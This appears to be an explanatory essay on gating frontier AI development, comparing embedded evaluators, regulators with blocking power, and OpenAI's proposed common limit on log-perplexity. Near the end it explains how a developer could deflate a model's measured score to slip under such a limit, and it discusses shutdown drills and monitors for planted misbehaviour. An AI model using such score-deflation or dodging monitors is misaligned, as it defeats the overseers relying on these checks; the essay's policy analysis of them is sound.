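A public body could collect the money and assign the evaluators instead. If five developers each had ten evaluators at $500,000 a year apiece, the total would be $25 million, about what Anthropic took in every three hours in the third quarter of 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster than building a private market from scratch.

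Some members of Congress want much more than access. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu says evaluators will have limited effect if a company can't control its models, and asks Amodei to certify that Anthropic can turn its models off. An evaluator could watch a shutdown drill and report whether it worked. But if the drill fails and the company carries on, the evaluator can only report that, so someone else needs the power to stop the model.

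### A regulator that can refuse

Anthropic has asked for such a power in three quite different forms. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models be treated like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve. The framework Anthropic (2026) published with his essay would have a government agency act on the results of mandatory tests. The second form was the draft bill the company circulated in September. The third came on 30 November in Amodei's five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail.

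| Version | What could be stopped | Grounds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| June proposal | Deployment | Unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research | The government, after an outside assessment |
| September draft bill | Release or use | An imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
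| November principles | Training, internal use and release | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards below the standard for the model's capability | A public authority |

Under the November principles, Heron's developer would have to assess the risks when it began training the model, and again when its staff began using it. A government agency or an authorised third party would test the model and audit the company. If the risk were unacceptable, the authority could follow a set procedure to stop training, internal use or release.

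One of the principles would also let the authority act without having to predict a disaster. Suppose the law requires a company training a model that can break into banks to be able to protect the model's weights from a criminal gang. Auditors playing the gang steal Heron's weights in a week. The authority could halt the training on that evidence alone, until the company withstands a second attempt.

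The draft bill would be much harder to use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an evaluator who found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Suppose Heron has a 5% chance of enabling a $30 billion attack, as in the earlier release example. The expected damage is $1.5 billion, but a judge could reasonably decide that a 5% chance isn't an imminent threat. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that the bill would bar every other federal department from suspending a model and override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation.

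Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to be able to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That sounds like a lower bar than an imminent threat. He said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because the ideas on pacing were new, and that the company would revise the part on state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi wasn't satisfied, because people treat a circulated bill as what its sponsor wants. He concluded that Anthropic would accept a weak law.

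There is a good argument for involving a judge. The government took Claude Fable 5 offline in June on doubtful legal authority and without a published standard. A court hearing would force officials to show their evidence and would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons. Because a hearing takes time, the law would need to keep the model locked until the judge rules.

A power to block, whoever holds it, would stop a developer from escaping its own rule by rewriting it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The developer would also gain nothing by picking a convenient reading of an unclear rule, because the official's reading would be the one that counts.

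The power depends on having enough staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed framework that requires a test by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, but lets the developer launch if the center misses its deadline. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and one team needs four weeks to test a model. The team could test 12 models in 48 working weeks, and the other 18 would be released untested. Three teams could test all 30. If untested models had to wait instead, developers would press Congress to fund the other two teams. A government could still weaken the gate by cutting the staff, as happened to the Pentagon's test office.

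OpenAI also supports binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, in addition to the FRONTIER Act in the House. Other lawmakers think this is far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

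### Capture and lost benefits

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. The risk is obvious here because one of those companies wrote the draft bill. Brivael Le Pogam, quoted earlier, expects the largest developers to write rules that keep newcomers out.

The June framework partly addresses his concern by covering only very large developers, as measured by revenue and spending, so a start-up would have no new duties until it was large. Amodei would also limit the blocking power to four named risks and add protections against political favouritism. Mandatory publication of decisions would also help, because outsiders could see whether officials treated similar models differently. None of this would stop a regulator from hiring its experts from the companies it oversees, or stop those experts from going back a few years later. Perhaps five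 companies do this work, so the regulator may have nowhere else to find experts.

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would avoid the problem by not regulating development at all. Large developers would publish their safety methods, and courts would deal with any harm under ordinary liability law. States could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years, while people worked out what they wanted from the technology. Liability works well when a product injures a few people and the maker can pay, but badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay or the victims can't prove which model the attacker used. The proposal came before the break-ins of 2026, which made the risks much less speculative. Amodei wants to add regulation while keeping liability, so a careless company could still be sued even if it had obeyed the safety law.

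A gate also delays the benefits a model would bring to people. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that had a cure a few years later. If a new model would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year, and a gate delays them by two months, about 17,000 people die whom the treatments would have saved. If the danger is an engineered disease that would kill ten million people, the gate must lower the chance of that disease by more than about 0.17 percentage points to save more lives than are lost to the delay.

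No evaluator can measure a change that small, so this arithmetic won't decide a real case. The delay may also do less harm than this estimate, because researchers could find some of the treatments with older models, and drug trials take years whatever the model. But a delay still needs a purpose, and two months is much easier to defend if evaluators spend it testing Heron properly than if Heron spends it in a queue.

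### A common limit on capability

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of gate, in which developers would agree on a level of capability that none of them would pass until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He suggested measuring capability with a number that developers already track during pretraining.

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each point in a test text, it gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that really came next the probability p, its penalty is −ln p, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as p falls. Log-perplexity is the average penalty over all N tokens of the text:

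L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Lower values are better, and perplexity is e^L. The geometric average probability the model gave to the right token is e^(−L). The table shows this probability for the values in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where Pachocki made his proposal.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
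| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | An unnamed model: groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet reached: further "transformative capabilities" of an unknown kind |

OpenAI measured these values on a sample of its internal code that it had kept out of training. Outsiders therefore can't check them without OpenAI's help, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. With that help, they can measure their own models on the same text. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the value for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

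Suppose the companies set the first limit at 0.70. A developer would predict Osprey's score from small training runs, then measure it at each checkpoint. If Osprey reached 0.70, pretraining would stop until the company had met an agreed milestone, such as a working successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought. The companies would then agree on the next limit. In their essay a week later, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman also wanted passing the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor the model.

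The score is the same whether a company calls its model a successor, an update or an experiment, so relabelling wouldn't help. It also falls when AI finds a better training method, which a limit on raw computation would miss. If every developer has the same limit, none of them can use a rival that went ahead as an excuse.

### Why the scores need adjusting

Two models can predict a text equally well and still get different log-perplexities. Suppose the next word is "password". One model treats it as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, for a penalty of −ln 0.25 = 1.386. Another splits it into "pass" and "word" and gives each a probability of 0.5, so the whole word still has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the total penalty is still 1.386. But log-perplexity is the average penalty per token, so the second model's is 0.693, half the first model's.

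The next table shows how this could affect a limit of 0.70. Both models have a total penalty of 200 on a 1,000-character text.

| Model | Tokens | Penalty per token | Penalty per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 300 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Model B would have to stop training and Model A could continue, even though they predict the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters removes the difference, because that number is the same however each model splits the text. Engineers usually divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text, and convert the result to bits. If each character takes one byte, both models score 0.20 / ln 2 = 0.29 bits per byte.

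How models are compared matters for a real agreement. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any limit. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. They are right about the adjustment, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested using bits per byte. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint was that it is impolite for a company that wants a common rule to leave its rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

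Some comparisons are unfair even after adjusting for text length. A model trained on code in OpenAI's style will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally able model that wasn't. The companies would need a varied set of test texts, and someone independent to keep them secret.

### What the measure misses

The most serious gap in a perplexity limit is that it can miss capabilities gained after pretraining. Pachocki points out that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Reasoning models appeared in the same period, so a limit set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have stopped GPT-4.5 but let the reasoning models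 through. The limit would therefore need to be paired with a measure that covers reinforcement learning, and Pachocki does write of "perplexity and other measurements".

Nobody knows how low the score can go, either. Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a log-perplexity above zero. If that floor is 0.30, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.60, the same step removes 44%. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements will mean larger leaps in ability, so evenly spaced limits could allow ever larger ones.

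A company near the limit also has a reason to make its model look worse. It could train the model to put 10% of its probability on nonsense at every step. Each correct token would then get nine-tenths of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.9 = 0.105 to the score. A model that scored 0.69 would now score about 0.80, and the company could restore it with a trivial change. An inspector who could see the full list of probabilities would spot this crude version at once, but probably not a subtle one. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that the measure would be easy to game, while Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

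Stein-Perlman also objects to limits on models in general. While companies wait at 0.70, their researchers keep finding better methods, so progress could jump when the limit moves or someone steals the methods. He would rather cap the computation companies use, or make them wait before deploying a new model. A cap on computing for research would slow the search for better methods, but it would also slow safety research unless the rule exempted it, and inspectors would then have to tell the two kinds of research apart.

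Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks perplexity is a natural measure to track and set limits on. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. According to thezvi, Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative. The company may have legal reasons to stay silent until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends. Its prospectus warns investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

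### Rivals in China

Neither an American law nor an agreement among American companies would bind a developer in China. Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If a Chinese company trained the first model able to automate AI research during an American pause, and used weaker safeguards, the pause would have made the world less safe.

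Amodei's reply is to slow China by other means. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. He would also better protect model weights and research secrets, and act against companies that train on the outputs of American models. thezvi agrees, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes.

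The argument is reasonable as long as the controls work. A six-week delay does little harm to a lead of six to twelve months, and better security around the weights would protect the lead during the delay. But the same controls make an agreement with China harder. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September plan an attempt to keep a monopoly and shut China out of global AI governance. Chinese officials have little reason to accept a common limit from a country that is trying to deny them chips, and until they accept one, American officials have little reason to relax the controls.

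Some small steps need less trust. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI argues for international standards that define good evidence and a minimum level of safeguards. A Chinese developer could follow such a standard without giving an American evaluator access, but then nobody abroad could check that it had followed the standard.

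### How the proposals compare

The table compares the proposals as they stood in early December 2026. For the regulator, it uses Amodei's November principles.

| Proposal | Does it act before the money is spent? | Is the decider independent? | Can others check compliance? | Does it bind rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases for training | Partly: after pretraining, before or during reinforcement learning | No, the developer decides | Only if outsiders see the case and the records behind it | No |
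| Embedded evaluators and internal audit | They can watch every stage but stop none | The evaluators are fairly independent, but the company decides | Yes, inside the company; the public sees less | Only companies that volunteer |
| A regulator with blocking power | Yes, if it reviews the risks before training begins | Yes, with protection from companies and politicians | Yes, with enough staff and access | In the United States, but not in China |
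| A common limit on log-perplexity | Yes, because small runs can predict the score | Nobody has named a decider | Partly, with shared test texts and honest scores | Only companies that sign |

Only the regulator could overrule a developer that wants to continue, and it would work best with the other three. Suppose Osprey's developer predicts from small runs that the model will fall below the common limit. That prediction triggers a review before pretraining starts. The developer submits a safety case, and embedded evaluators check it against what they see every day. The regulator reads both the safety case and the evaluators' findings, and the developer cannot train Osprey while the decision is pending.

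Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could build part of this without Congress. According to thezvi, they plan to set up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could hold the secret test texts and publish the scores. However, an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may break competition law, and Amodei has said that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. A company could also leave a voluntary body when its participation mattered most.

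A regulator with all of this would still have to know what result should let Osprey through. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone can currently get strong evidence that it is safe to go on, even when it is safe. If he is right, an honest regulator would keep the gate shut for years, which amounts to the ban that Casar wants and Amodei rejects. The pressure to open it would grow with every month of lost revenue, and officials might accept weak safety cases because no strong ones existed. A narrower requirement would be easier to enforce early on, because an auditor can already test whether a company's weights are hard to steal, whether its monitor catches planted misbehaviour and whether its staff can shut a model down.
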